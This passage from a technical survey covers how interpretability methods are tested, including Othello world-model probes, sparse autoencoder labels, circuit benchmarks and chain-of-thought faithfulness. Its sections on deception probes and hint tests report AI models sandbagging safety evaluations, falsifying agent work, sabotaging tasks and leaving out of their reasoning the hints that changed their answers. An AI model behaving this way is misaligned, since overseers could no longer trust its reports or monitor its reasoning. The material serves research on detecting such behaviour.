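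In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares such as "A4". The training data included no boards, but the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. They trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20.4 per cent of squares wrong, not much better than the 26.7 per cent for a network with random weights. A probe with a hidden layer got only 1.7 per cent wrong at the model's best layer, compared with more than 25 per cent for the random network.

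The successful probe was nonlinear, so it might have computed the board state itself, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. This is less likely because the same kind of probe failed on the random network, but training could also have stored the list of moves in a form that was easier for the probe to use. Li and colleagues therefore adjusted the activations until the probe output a different state for one square. They then compared the N legal moves on the edited board with the model's top N predictions, counting wrong and missing moves as errors. Over 1,000 positions, the average was 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it. The edit also worked on boards that can't occur in legal play (0.06 errors against 2.59).

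A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes could recover the board state after all. They changed the labels from black, white and empty to mine, yours and empty, relative to the player about to move, and accuracy rose from about 75 to 99.6 per cent. The new labels help because working out a disc's colour from them requires multiplication, which a linear probe can't do. If mine is +1 and yours is −1, and black's turn is +1 and white's turn is −1, a disc is black when the product of the two is +1. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same accuracy, 99.5 per cent, with the new labels.

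Nanda and colleagues could then edit the board by adding the probe's direction to the activations:

h′ = h + αw

where α sets the size of the push. This left 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the edit, so the simpler method worked as well as the old one. The earlier linear probes had failed because of their labels, and a low probe score in general doesn't show that a model lacks the information.

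The board doesn't explain everything the model does. From about the middle of the game, the right moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the full board. Edits still worked in these positions (0.112 errors), so Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has more than one way of finding legal moves. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) cites later evidence that the model's representation is fragile, especially when different boards allow the same next moves.

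The result also does not automatically carry over to other models. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, report that seven language models trained on Othello encode the board layout. But *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) found that the gradients of its board probes were almost at right angles to those of the next-move predictor. It interprets this as a sign that the board representation read by the probes had little causal influence on the moves.

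### Probes for deception

Researchers also train probes to warn people when a language model is being deceptive. Such a probe can work even if the model doesn't use the direction the probe reads, but it has to keep working on new topics and settings.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on two simple datasets. In one, they instructed the model to be honest or deceptive; the other contained short role-plays. They tested the probes on responses from more realistic scenarios, such as a model underperforming on purpose in a safety evaluation, and the AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set so that 1 per cent of ordinary chat responses raised a false alarm, the probe caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses. The researchers consider this insufficient as a robust defence. If one response in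 1,000 were deceptive, 100,000 responses would produce at least 95 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones.

A probe with a high AUROC can also miss many cases when few false alarms are allowed. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsified work by AI agents. At a threshold where 2 per cent of neutral turns raised a false alarm, the probe caught 56.8 per cent of the deceptive sessions. At a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, it caught 18.9 per cent. Because every turn can raise a false alarm, an honest session of 20 turns would have a 33 per cent chance of at least one at the 2 per cent rate, if false alarms were independent. The agents ran on Gemini, but the probe used activations from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the recorded sessions. The probe may detect deceptive text well, but it can't show what happened inside Gemini.

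A probe can perform much worse in a new setting. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trained five probes on pairs of examples with identical assistant answers. Only the system prompt differed, telling the model to be honest in one example and deceptive in the other. The probes had AUROCs between 0.948 and 1.000 on held-out pairs, and four of the five also scored above 0.95 on a new dataset with the same design. On role-plays, where the answer itself was honest or deceptive, the best score was 0.706. The probes may have learned to recognise an instruction to deceive, since the instruction was the only difference within each training pair. Model size may also matter, as the probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reached 0.964 on the role-plays with a 70-billion-parameter model.

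More varied training data can make probes more robust. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that probes with an AUROC above 0.96 on clean benchmarks were fragile when the data changed. After training on several writing styles, they averaged an AUROC of 0.979 to 0.983 on styles that were not in the training data. This is good evidence that narrow training data caused the failures across styles, but a new kind of deception may be harder to detect than deception in a new style.

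### Labelling what the model believes

If a triage model writes "suspected sepsis" and the patient turns out to have a drug reaction, the answer is false but not deceptive. A probe trained on true and false statements learns any difference in their activations that separates them, which might reflect how common the statements are in ordinary text. Labelling an answer as deceptive because the model was told to deceive can also be wrong, since the model may have given the same answer without that instruction.

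A better label records whether the model's answer matches what it believes. Belief has to be defined by something measurable, such as the answer the model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt favours another one. *Telling FIBS* (2026) elicits this belief and tests whether probes can detect if an answer given under pressure matches it. It also tests probes on politically motivated falsehoods, since models developed in China often repeat the government's position on sensitive questions. On these falsehoods, the best type of probe had an AUROC of 0.98 and a linear probe had 0.89. In tests of sabotage by AI agents, with the false alarm rate held at 1 per cent, the best probe for each agent flagged more of the steps after the sabotage began than a separate language model or the agent's own reports did.

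The elicited belief is also model output, so it can differ from what the model would otherwise treat as true. Researchers can ask the question in several ways and discard cases where the answers differ. They can also test the probe on cases where the model's belief is false. In an honest mistake, the model states something false that it has consistently given as its answer. In a failed lie, the model tries to mislead the user but says something true because its own belief is false. A deception probe should flag only the failed lie, while a probe that tracks truth will flag only the honest mistake.

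## Testing descriptions of internal features and circuits

Because a sparse autoencoder's features come without labels, each one needs a description, and the description needs a test.

### From an activation to a labelled feature

A sparse autoencoder is a network with one hidden layer. It computes feature values f from an activation h, then rebuilds the activation from them:

f = ReLU(E h + b)

ĥ = D f + c

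ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the vectors b and c to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding, and the second penalises active features, so the network learns to use only a few at a time. Some versions keep the k largest values and set the rest to zero. Each column of D is a feature's direction, the vector that the feature adds to the rebuilt activation. One public autoencoder for GPT-2 Small has 32,768 features for activations of 768 numbers. The rebuilt activation is never exact, so a test that edits a feature should use the unedited autoencoder's output as its baseline. Otherwise the measured effect includes the rebuilding error.

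Automatic labelling began with neurons, the individual units of a model's feed-forward blocks. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. Researchers now apply the same procedure to autoencoder features:

1. Run the model over many texts and record the feature's activation at every token.
2. Show a second language model the texts on which the feature was most active, with the activations, and ask for a short description.
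3. Give the description and some texts, without the activations, to a simulator, which is a language model that predicts the activation at each token.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

Suppose the label is "signs of serious infection", and these are the activations for six tokens of the triage note:

| | daughter | Confused | 38.9 | 92/54 | infection | screen |
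|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Predicted from the label | 0 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 2 |

The correlation is 0.66. The largest error is on the blood pressure. The simulator reasonably treated it as a sign of serious infection, but the feature does not respond to it. "Fever and infection" would probably be a better label. Doubling every prediction would leave the score at 0.66, because correlation does not depend on scale.

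Just over 1,000 of the GPT-2 neurons, about 0.3 per cent, had labels that scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI acknowledged in its summary of the work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, that the labels describe which text activates a neuron but not the neuron's later effects. A neuron that is active on full stops might cause later layers to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might be used to count sentences.

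*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced two tests that need only yes-or-no judgements. In detection, a language model reads a feature's label and judges whether each text activates the feature. In fuzzing, the language model judges whether the marked tokens in each text fit the label.

### When a good score is weak evidence

Suppose a feature activates at 8 on "sepsis" and at 2 on any mention of a fever. If all the active test texts come from its strongest activations, the label "mentions of sepsis" will score very well, even though the feature is active on far more texts about fevers. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the GPT-2 XL labels more strictly, checking whether each neuron was active on all the texts that referred to the labelled concept and on no others. Even the labels with the highest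 confidence scores had high error rates. Test texts should therefore cover the whole range of activations and include similar texts on which the feature is inactive.

The way researchers cut and mark the texts can also reveal the answer. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website of feature labels. The active examples are 17-token windows cut around the strongest activation, which falls on the ninth token in 91.3 per cent of them. Chen tried a rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked. Over 500 features, the rule's balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on active and inactive examples) was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the label.

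Neuronpedia didn't store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them from the software. If the marks in the inactive examples were placed at random instead, the rule's accuracy would be 0.880. But a rule that only counts the marks, regardless of their positions, reached 0.969. The language models rarely followed the ninth-token cue in the few examples where it pointed to the wrong answer, so they may well have been using the labels. Even so, a score of 0.838 is poor evidence for a label, because a rule that ignores the label can score higher.

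Shuffling the labels between features is a good control. Chen took random windows of ordinary text and had a commercial decision model, Jev, simulate 49 features. The correlation was 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so the labels carried information.

Scores also vary with choices that have nothing to do with the feature. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders for two language models, varying the texts, the random draw of examples, the labelling model and the wording of the labels. On all four metrics, these choices together explained more of the variation in scores than the autoencoder's design did. For simulation on the smaller model, the random draw alone accounted for 59 per cent of the variance and the design for less than 7 per cent. The ten features with the best simulation or detection scores in one draw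 overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. Average scores were much more stable, so a paper's average can be reproducible even if its list of well-explained features is largely due to chance.

Adebayo and colleagues' check with scrambled weights works here too. Chen cites work by Heap and colleagues in which autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights scored well on standard metrics. Even a random network gives each word its own starting vector, so an autoencoder may find a feature for "fever", and the label "the word fever" would be accurate even though the network has learned nothing about fevers. Anyone who claims that a feature reflects something the model learned should run the same labelling and scoring on a scrambled copy of the model and report both results.

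### Steering a feature to test its label

Researchers test whether a label describes a feature's effect on the output by steering, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activation. Nanda and colleagues did this with the directions of their Othello probes. If "signs of serious infection" describes the feature's effect, steering should make the triage model more likely to write "urgent".

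Labels often fail this test. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found that even the most confident neuron labels had little or no causal efficacy. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) studied features whose most activating texts were disclaimers in which an AI describes itself as an AI. Steering these features also produced a contemplative voice in a Qwen model and a collective "we" in a Gemma model. The label correctly described when the features were active but did not cover these effects. A single steering test may also miss a feature's effect, because the effect can depend on context. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), a feature can make a coherent contribution without always favouring the same output words.

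*SAEExplainer* (2026) turns the steering test into a multiple-choice question. An LLM judge receives a feature's label and three sets of texts. The model under study generated one set while researchers steered the labelled feature, and the other two while they steered random features. The judge must pick the set produced by steering the labelled feature, so random guessing succeeds a third of the time. The researchers adjust the steering strength so that each feature has a similar overall effect on the model's output probabilities, because otherwise the judge could just pick the strangest texts.

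AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, penalises strange texts directly. An LLM judge gives each steered text 0, 1 or 2 for containing the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency, and the final score is the harmonic mean of the three (*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, 2025). A text that gets 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 0 for fluency therefore scores 0, whereas the ordinary average would be 1.33. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues note in *MIB* (2025) that sparse autoencoders perform poorly on AxBench compared with simple steering baselines, so someone who only wants to change a model's behaviour may not need an autoencoder.

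### Attributing an output to features

Attribution methods can score features instead of words. Xie and Al-Moubayed (October 2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared such scores with the effects of steering. They used sentences from film reviews and the 32,768-feature autoencoder for GPT-2 Small. They trained a linear probe and a small neural network to predict from the features whether a sentence was positive, then attributed those predictions to individual features. They then steered each of 116 features at the last token and measured how much GPT-2's own preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

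| Score for each feature | Rank correlation with size of effect | Rank correlation with direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution (linear probe) | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Weight in the linear probe | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| Shapley values (neural network) | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Integrated gradients (neural network) | 0.278 | −0.046 |

The attributions gave some indication of which features mattered, but showed almost nothing about the direction of their effects. The probe's weights were more accurate than the attributions about the direction of the effects, but less accurate about their size.

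The formula suggests why. For a linear probe, all three attribution methods that Xie and Al-Moubayed used give the same average score:

score = probe weight × (average activation in test sentences − average activation in reference sentences)

Both sets of sentences come from the same collection, so the difference between a feature's average activations on them is small and its sign may be largely chance. For example, a feature with a weight of 0.5 and average activations of 1.1 and 1.2 has a score of −0.05, although the probe treats it as evidence for a positive review. Scores for single sentences avoid this averaging. Among active features, when features were deleted instead of steered, the correlation between single-sentence scores and direction was 0.144, compared with −0.311 for the averaged scores.

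The study has other limits. The attributions explained the probe's predictions, whereas steering measured the language model's behaviour, so some of the mismatch may reflect a real difference between the probe and the model. When Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the steering test with ten random sets of 20 features, no correlation remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. They also tested attribution on edits with a known effect on sentiment. It identified the features that had changed with an AUROC of 0.792 when they added a short clause containing a sentiment word, but only 0.520 when they deleted such a word. GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction for only 70 per cent of the additions and 77 per cent of the deletions, so the reference standard was itself unreliable.

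*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) reports nearly the opposite. Its attributions had the same sign as the steering effect in all 380 cases where researchers had picked features by their coefficients, while the coefficients had the wrong sign in 21 to 50 per cent of cases. Neither score reliably predicts the direction of a steering effect in general, and testing the features directly by steering takes little compute.

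### Finding a circuit by patching

To find a circuit, researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect and swap activations between the runs. This is activation patching. In the triage example, the second note could have a normal blood pressure and otherwise be identical:

1. Run the model on the original note and record m, the score for "urgent" minus the score for "routine" before softmax.
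2. Run it on the altered note and save every activation.
3. Run the original again, but replace one component's activation with the saved one.
4. Record how far m falls, restore the component, and move on to the next.

A large fall means that the component carries information about the blood pressure that affects the priority. The test can detect only components that respond to a difference between the two notes, so components that respond to the fever will show no effect, because both notes contain it.

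Researchers usually patch edges, the connections between components, but a model has far too many to test each one exactly. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, includes the common shortcuts. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates each edge's effect by multiplying the change in activation by the gradient of m. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two runs, as integrated gradients does. ACDC removes edges one at a time and leaves an edge out if the output barely changes without it.

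### Faithful, complete and minimal

To measure a circuit's faithfulness, researchers patch everything outside it and see how much of the model's preference survives. Mueller and colleagues use

faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(empty)] / [m(model) − m(empty)]

where "empty" is the model with every component patched. If m is 4 for the triage model, −2 for the empty circuit and 3.4 for the circuit, faithfulness is 5.4 / 6 = 0.9.

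A circuit can be faithful and still leave out half the mechanism. Suppose heads A and B both carry the blood pressure to later layers, and either is enough. A circuit with only A has a faithfulness of 1. Disabling A shows that this circuit is incomplete, because it breaks the circuit but not the full model, which still has B. Wang and colleagues also tested for completeness when they studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". They disabled the same components in the circuit and in the full model and checked whether both changed by the same amount.

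A circuit is minimal if it has no superfluous components. Removing head A has no effect while head B is still in the circuit, but A is not superfluous, because removing it does have an effect once B is gone. To test a component, researchers therefore look for a set of other components whose removal makes it matter. Large circuits have too many sets to try them all, so researchers test a sample or choose sets by hand.

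Mueller and colleagues' Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) measures faithfulness for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the edges to all of them, instead of choosing a single circuit. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. The two measures differ when a circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the model does. For example, a circuit that leaves out components working against the right answer might favour that answer 1.5 times as strongly, which raises CPR but counts as an error of 0.5 under CMD. CMD is the better measure for explaining what a model does, as opposed to finding what helps it.

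### Models whose workings are known

Even a faithful circuit may not be the one the model uses, so researchers have built models in which they know the right answer.

Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2023, translates a short program into the weights of a transformer. Each component's function is known, so an explanation method that selects the wrong components has failed. But a method that works on compiled models may fail on trained ones, because compiled models keep their variables separate, while a trained model may mix many features in the same activation.

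The networks in InterpBench, by Gupta and colleagues (2024), are closer to ordinary models because they learn their weights by gradient descent, with a training objective that makes them implement a given circuit. Researchers can then check how well a method separates the circuit's edges from the rest. Mueller and colleagues point out that the tasks are relatively simple because the circuits were designed by hand. An ordinary model may also spread one job over many redundant components, which a designer has no reason to do.

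To test autoencoders, researchers generate artificial activations by adding together a few features from a known dictionary, then check whether the autoencoder recovers that dictionary. Passing shows that it can recover features when activations are sums of a few of them, but whether activations in language models have that form is an open question. Recovering a feature's direction doesn't guarantee that an edit will work. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a match that pointed exactly opposite to the true feature, which counts as correct when the comparison ignores sign. The paper's first steering test pushed the wrong way, and the measured effect was exactly 0.

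Synthetic data can also test the benchmarks themselves. *SAEBench* (2025) collects measures of autoencoder quality, including label scores and the accuracy of probes that use only a few features. It reports that Matryoshka autoencoders, which arrange features in a hierarchy, separate concepts far better than older designs, although they reconstruct their input slightly less accurately. Label scores give a less clear result, as van der Ben and colleagues found that Matryoshka and standard autoencoders differed by 0.44 standard deviations on simulation but by 0.01 on fuzzing. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) therefore audits six SAEBench evaluations by training autoencoders on synthetic data with about 16,000 known features and checking whether each score tracks the autoencoder's true quality.

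### What the MIB results show

MIB covers four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B, and tasks that include Wang and colleagues' sentences, arithmetic and school science questions. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model with a known circuit for the sentence task, following InterpBench. These are some of their results:

| Method | Known circuit (AUROC, higher is better) | Sentences, GPT-2 Small (CMD, lower is better) | Hard science questions, Llama (CMD) |
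|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | not run |
| EAP, with average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| EAP, with activations from the second prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.22 |

Gradient methods easily beat random scores, and EAP-IG did best overall, but the two reference standards rank the methods differently. EAP with average activations was the best of these methods at finding the known edges but much worse than the other patching methods on GPT-2's sentences. This is partly because MIB computes CMD with activations from the second prompt, which favours methods that use the same operation. Exact patching, the most faithful on GPT-2, did worse than chance on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suspect that they ran it on too few examples, and add that testing edges one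 at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that combining the scores of several methods in a shared task on MIB raised CPR on GPT-2's sentences to 2.43, from 1.85 for EAP-IG. CPR can exceed 1 only if circuits overshoot. According to *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), overshooting also accounts for most of the CPR lead that a newer method, Matryoshka Attribution, has on MIB, and the paper's own method does better on CMD.

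Comparisons between methods also depend on circuit size. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), ACDC's circuits kept 79 to 99 per cent of the full model's accuracy in four of the larger models tested. EAP-IG circuits of the same size kept 2 to 15 per cent, and needed many more edges to match ACDC's accuracy. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares four methods more fairly by using the same 100 prompts for each and controlling for circuit size.

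A circuit can also score well on average without explaining the model's mistakes. Llama answered 464 of the hard science questions in MIB's public test set correctly and 122 incorrectly. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) separates the two groups to examine whether circuits explain the errors. A hospital investigating a wrong triage rating, for example, would need an explanation of that error.

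MIB's other track tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular variable. In 17 + 25, adding the units gives a 1 to carry, while in 30 + 47 there is nothing to carry. If certain features hold the carried digit, copying them from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of such swaps that produce the expected output, averaged over layers. For Gemma-2 2B:

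| Features that researchers swap | Continent of a city | Answer to a multiple-choice question | Carried digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions trained for the variable | 75 | 95 | 31 |
| Selected numbers from the raw activation | 66 | 84 | 33 |
| Selected autoencoder features | 64 | 73 | 32 |
| The whole activation | 48 | 61 | 29 |

Mueller and colleagues found that, on most tasks, autoencoder features did no better than individual values in the raw activation, although the same procedure selected both. Results for the carried digit were at chance, so the model may not use one.

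Training a more flexible transformation of the activation raises the scores. In the shared task, a nonlinear transformation raised the score for continents in Llama from 75 to 83. But Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough transformation can find almost any variable, including one the model doesn't have. Hewitt and Liang's control task exposed the same weakness in large probes. Researchers could test for this by running the search on a network with random weights. If it succeeds there too, the success comes from the transformation rather than the model.

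## Testing the explanations a model writes about itself

Researchers can get an explanation from a model just by prompting it, without the access to its internals that labelling features and tracing circuits require. Anyone can read the explanation, but it is still model output, so researchers have to test it like any other claim about the model.

### Reasons before the answer and reasons after it

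A chain of thought can influence the answer, so a researcher can shorten it or insert a mistake and see whether the answer changes. This test doesn't work for a justification written after the answer, because the justification can't have influenced it. The researcher can instead change the prompt and check whether the new answer is the one the justification implies, which also works for chains of thought.

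Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before a shorter reply, which may include its own explanation. A study has to state whether it tested the chain of thought or the explanation in the reply.

Fluency is weak evidence that either text gives the real cause. Developers train chat models to write coherent, helpful text. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that the models tend to agree with their users, so the explanations often fit what users already believe. They cite studies in which people found self-explanations persuasive even when the answer was wrong.

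In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74 per cent of the time. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 per cent of the time. Its explanations mentioned the candidates' traits or skills in more than 80 per cent of cases and their ages in more than 60 per cent, but never their gender. One explanation cited the younger candidate's problem-solving skills and another, after the swap, cited the older candidate's experience, and either would satisfy a reader who saw only one version of the question.

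### The hint test

The most common test of self-explanations plants a known influence in the prompt:

1. Ask a question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of those explanations acknowledge the hint.

acknowledgement rate = switched cases that acknowledge the hint / all switched cases

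In the triage example, the hint could be "The consultant thinks this is routine". If the model switches from "urgent" to "routine" and writes only about the patient's recent treatment, its explanation has left out the hint that changed the answer.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reprints two of their prompts, which ask whether "LeBron James took a corner kick" is a plausible sentence. It isn't, because James plays basketball. In one prompt, the right option in every worked example is (A). In the other, the user writes that they think the answer is A. Models often changed their answers to fit such cues, typically without mentioning the cues in their chains of thought.

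Anthropic applied the test to two reasoning models in 2025, using six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. When reinforcement learning made models use hints more often, they mentioned using them less than 2 per cent of the time.

Young then tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions. The rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the number of parameters did little to predict them. They also depended on the hint and on who judged the explanations:

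| Hint | Switched cases | Acknowledged, single judge (%) | Acknowledged, keywords and panel (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The grading system expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone took this answer from the key without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4 | 88.4 |

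Both columns classify the same explanations. The single judge, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other method accepted any phrase such as "the professor believes" as an acknowledgement, and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three language models. A model that mentions the professor but gives other grounds for its answer could therefore pass the second test and fail the first. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first under one method, at 98.9 per cent, and seventh under the other, at 68.3 per cent. No people labelled a sample of the explanations, so it is unclear which method is more accurate.

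DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent with the single judge, almost twice Anthropic's figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Acknowledgement rates therefore depend on the model, the hints and the judge, so comparing rates from different studies is risky.

Models sometimes switch to the target answer for reasons unrelated to the hint, which can also lower the rate at which their explanations mention it. For a sixth hint, Young moved the target answer to the first position without adding any text, and the models switched to it in 186 of 5,976 runs, or 3 per cent. If each of the other hints also had 186 unrelated switches, these would make up 29 per cent of the cases for the earlier-conversation hint and 6 per cent for the stolen key. Some of the explanations that didn't mention an earlier conversation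 may therefore have been right to leave it out. A simple control is to repeat the original question without a hint and count how often the model switches to the target anyway.

A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 and 0 per cent. Young calls this suppression, but a short reply leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Evidence of suppression would have to show that replies omit hints more often than they omit other reasons of similar importance. Either way, anyone reading only the replies will miss most of the acknowledgements. This matters for safety because developers monitor chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI made a statement on the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning in September 2026.

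### When leaving out the hint may be right

Suppose the hint is "The consultant suspects sepsis". The model writes that the fever and low blood pressure after a recent infection suggest sepsis, and gives that answer. If the same reasoning would have led it to "sepsis" without the hint, the explanation gives a real reason for the answer, and the consultant's opinion only prompted the model to find it.

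Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measured how much of a hint's influence passes through the reasoning. They combined the question with and without the hint with the reasoning that the model had written in each case, and recorded p, the probability of the hinted answer:

direct effect = p(hinted question, original reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning)

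indirect effect = p(original question, hinted reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning)

If p is 0.10 with the original question and reasoning, and adding only the hint raises it to 0.30, the direct effect is 0.20. If substituting only the new reasoning raises p from 0.10 to 0.45, the indirect effect is 0.35. With a hint attributed to a Stanford professor, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three small models and all three datasets, so the reasoning influenced the answer even though it didn't mention the hint. But a hint that slanted the reasoning towards a bad answer would also have a large indirect effect, so this result doesn't show that omitting the hint from the reasoning was harmless.

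Zaman and Srivastava argue that many of these explanations are incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a short text can't list everything that influenced an answer. As evidence, they sampled many explanations per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k would mention the hint. For Gemma 3 4B and the professor hint, this chance reached almost 0.9 at k = 16. However, a model that mentioned the hint in only 13 per cent of its explanations would score about the same (1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 0.89), and a user who read one of them would usually learn nothing about the hint. When the hint was in the metadata, taking more samples hardly raised this chance for these small models.

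Their LLM judge was also weak. Only 36 per cent of the explanations it marked as mentioning the hint did so, and it found only 31 per cent of the explanations that mentioned the hint. When they repeated two of their other tests on explanations that contained none of the hint's words, they reached the same conclusions.

### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, edited the chains of thought of a 175-billion-parameter chat model in four ways:

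- They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for the answer.
- They inserted a mistake, let the model continue from there, and asked for the answer.
- They replaced the reasoning with dots, to see whether the extra computation was enough to improve the answers.
- They reworded it, to see whether the exact phrasing carried hidden information.

In one problem, 30 per cent of a population own a television and 24 per cent of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two and chose 7.2 per cent. After the researchers changed 24 to 20 in the reasoning, the model calculated 6 per cent and picked 4.67 per cent, the closest option below that. Its answer followed the written reasoning even though the reasoning now contained a mistake.

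The dots did not improve accuracy, and rewording the reasoning made little difference. The results of the other two edits varied widely between tasks. To summarise them, the researchers plotted how often the model kept its original answer against how much of the reasoning came before the edit, and measured the area above the curve. An area of 0 means the edits never changed the answer.

| Task | Area, cutting | Area, mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) |
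|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| Logic questions | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| Easy school science | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

On easy science questions, the chain of thought changed the answer less than 10 per cent of the time, compared with more than 60 per cent for algebra. But a low rate shows only that the model didn't need the text to reach its answer. A triage model may be able to classify "BP 92/54" as "urgent" without writing anything. If it writes "the blood pressure is low, so this is urgent", the sentence is redundant but may still be true. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning can be faithful even if the model had determined the answer before writing it.

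Scores on these tests are hard to compare between models of different ability. Lanham and colleagues found that larger models scored worse on most tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest that such results may arise because capable models can reach the right answer despite incomplete or mistaken reasoning. A model's score could therefore fall as the model improves, even if its explanations are no less accurate.

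An explanation can also score high while omitting a cause of the answer. Suppose the female nurse's gender had led GPT-3.5 to generate praise for her skills, and that praise had then led it to choose her. Removing the praise would change the answer, so the explanation would pass the test without mentioning gender.

Another problem is that a fact deleted from the reasoning remains in the model's weights, so the model may reconstruct it. Tutek and colleagues therefore train the model to forget one reasoning step at a time, then check whether this changes the answer it gives without a chain of thought. Zaman and Srivastava used this method on explanations that had failed the hint test, but could test only cases where the model gave the same answer with and without its reasoning. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the explanations they could test contained a step that changed the answer when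 forgotten. When they replaced the reasoning with dots, the answer changed in more than 20 per cent of cases in many settings, and the highest figure was 60 per cent.

### Changing a concept in the question

Hint tests add something artificial to the prompt. Matton and colleagues instead change concepts that are already there, such as a candidate's gender or a patient's symptoms. A second language model lists the concepts in a question and rewrites it with one of them changed or removed. They measure how far the answers shift using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical:

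effect of a concept = average of Σ P(answer | changed question) × ln [ P(answer | changed question) / P(answer | original question) ]

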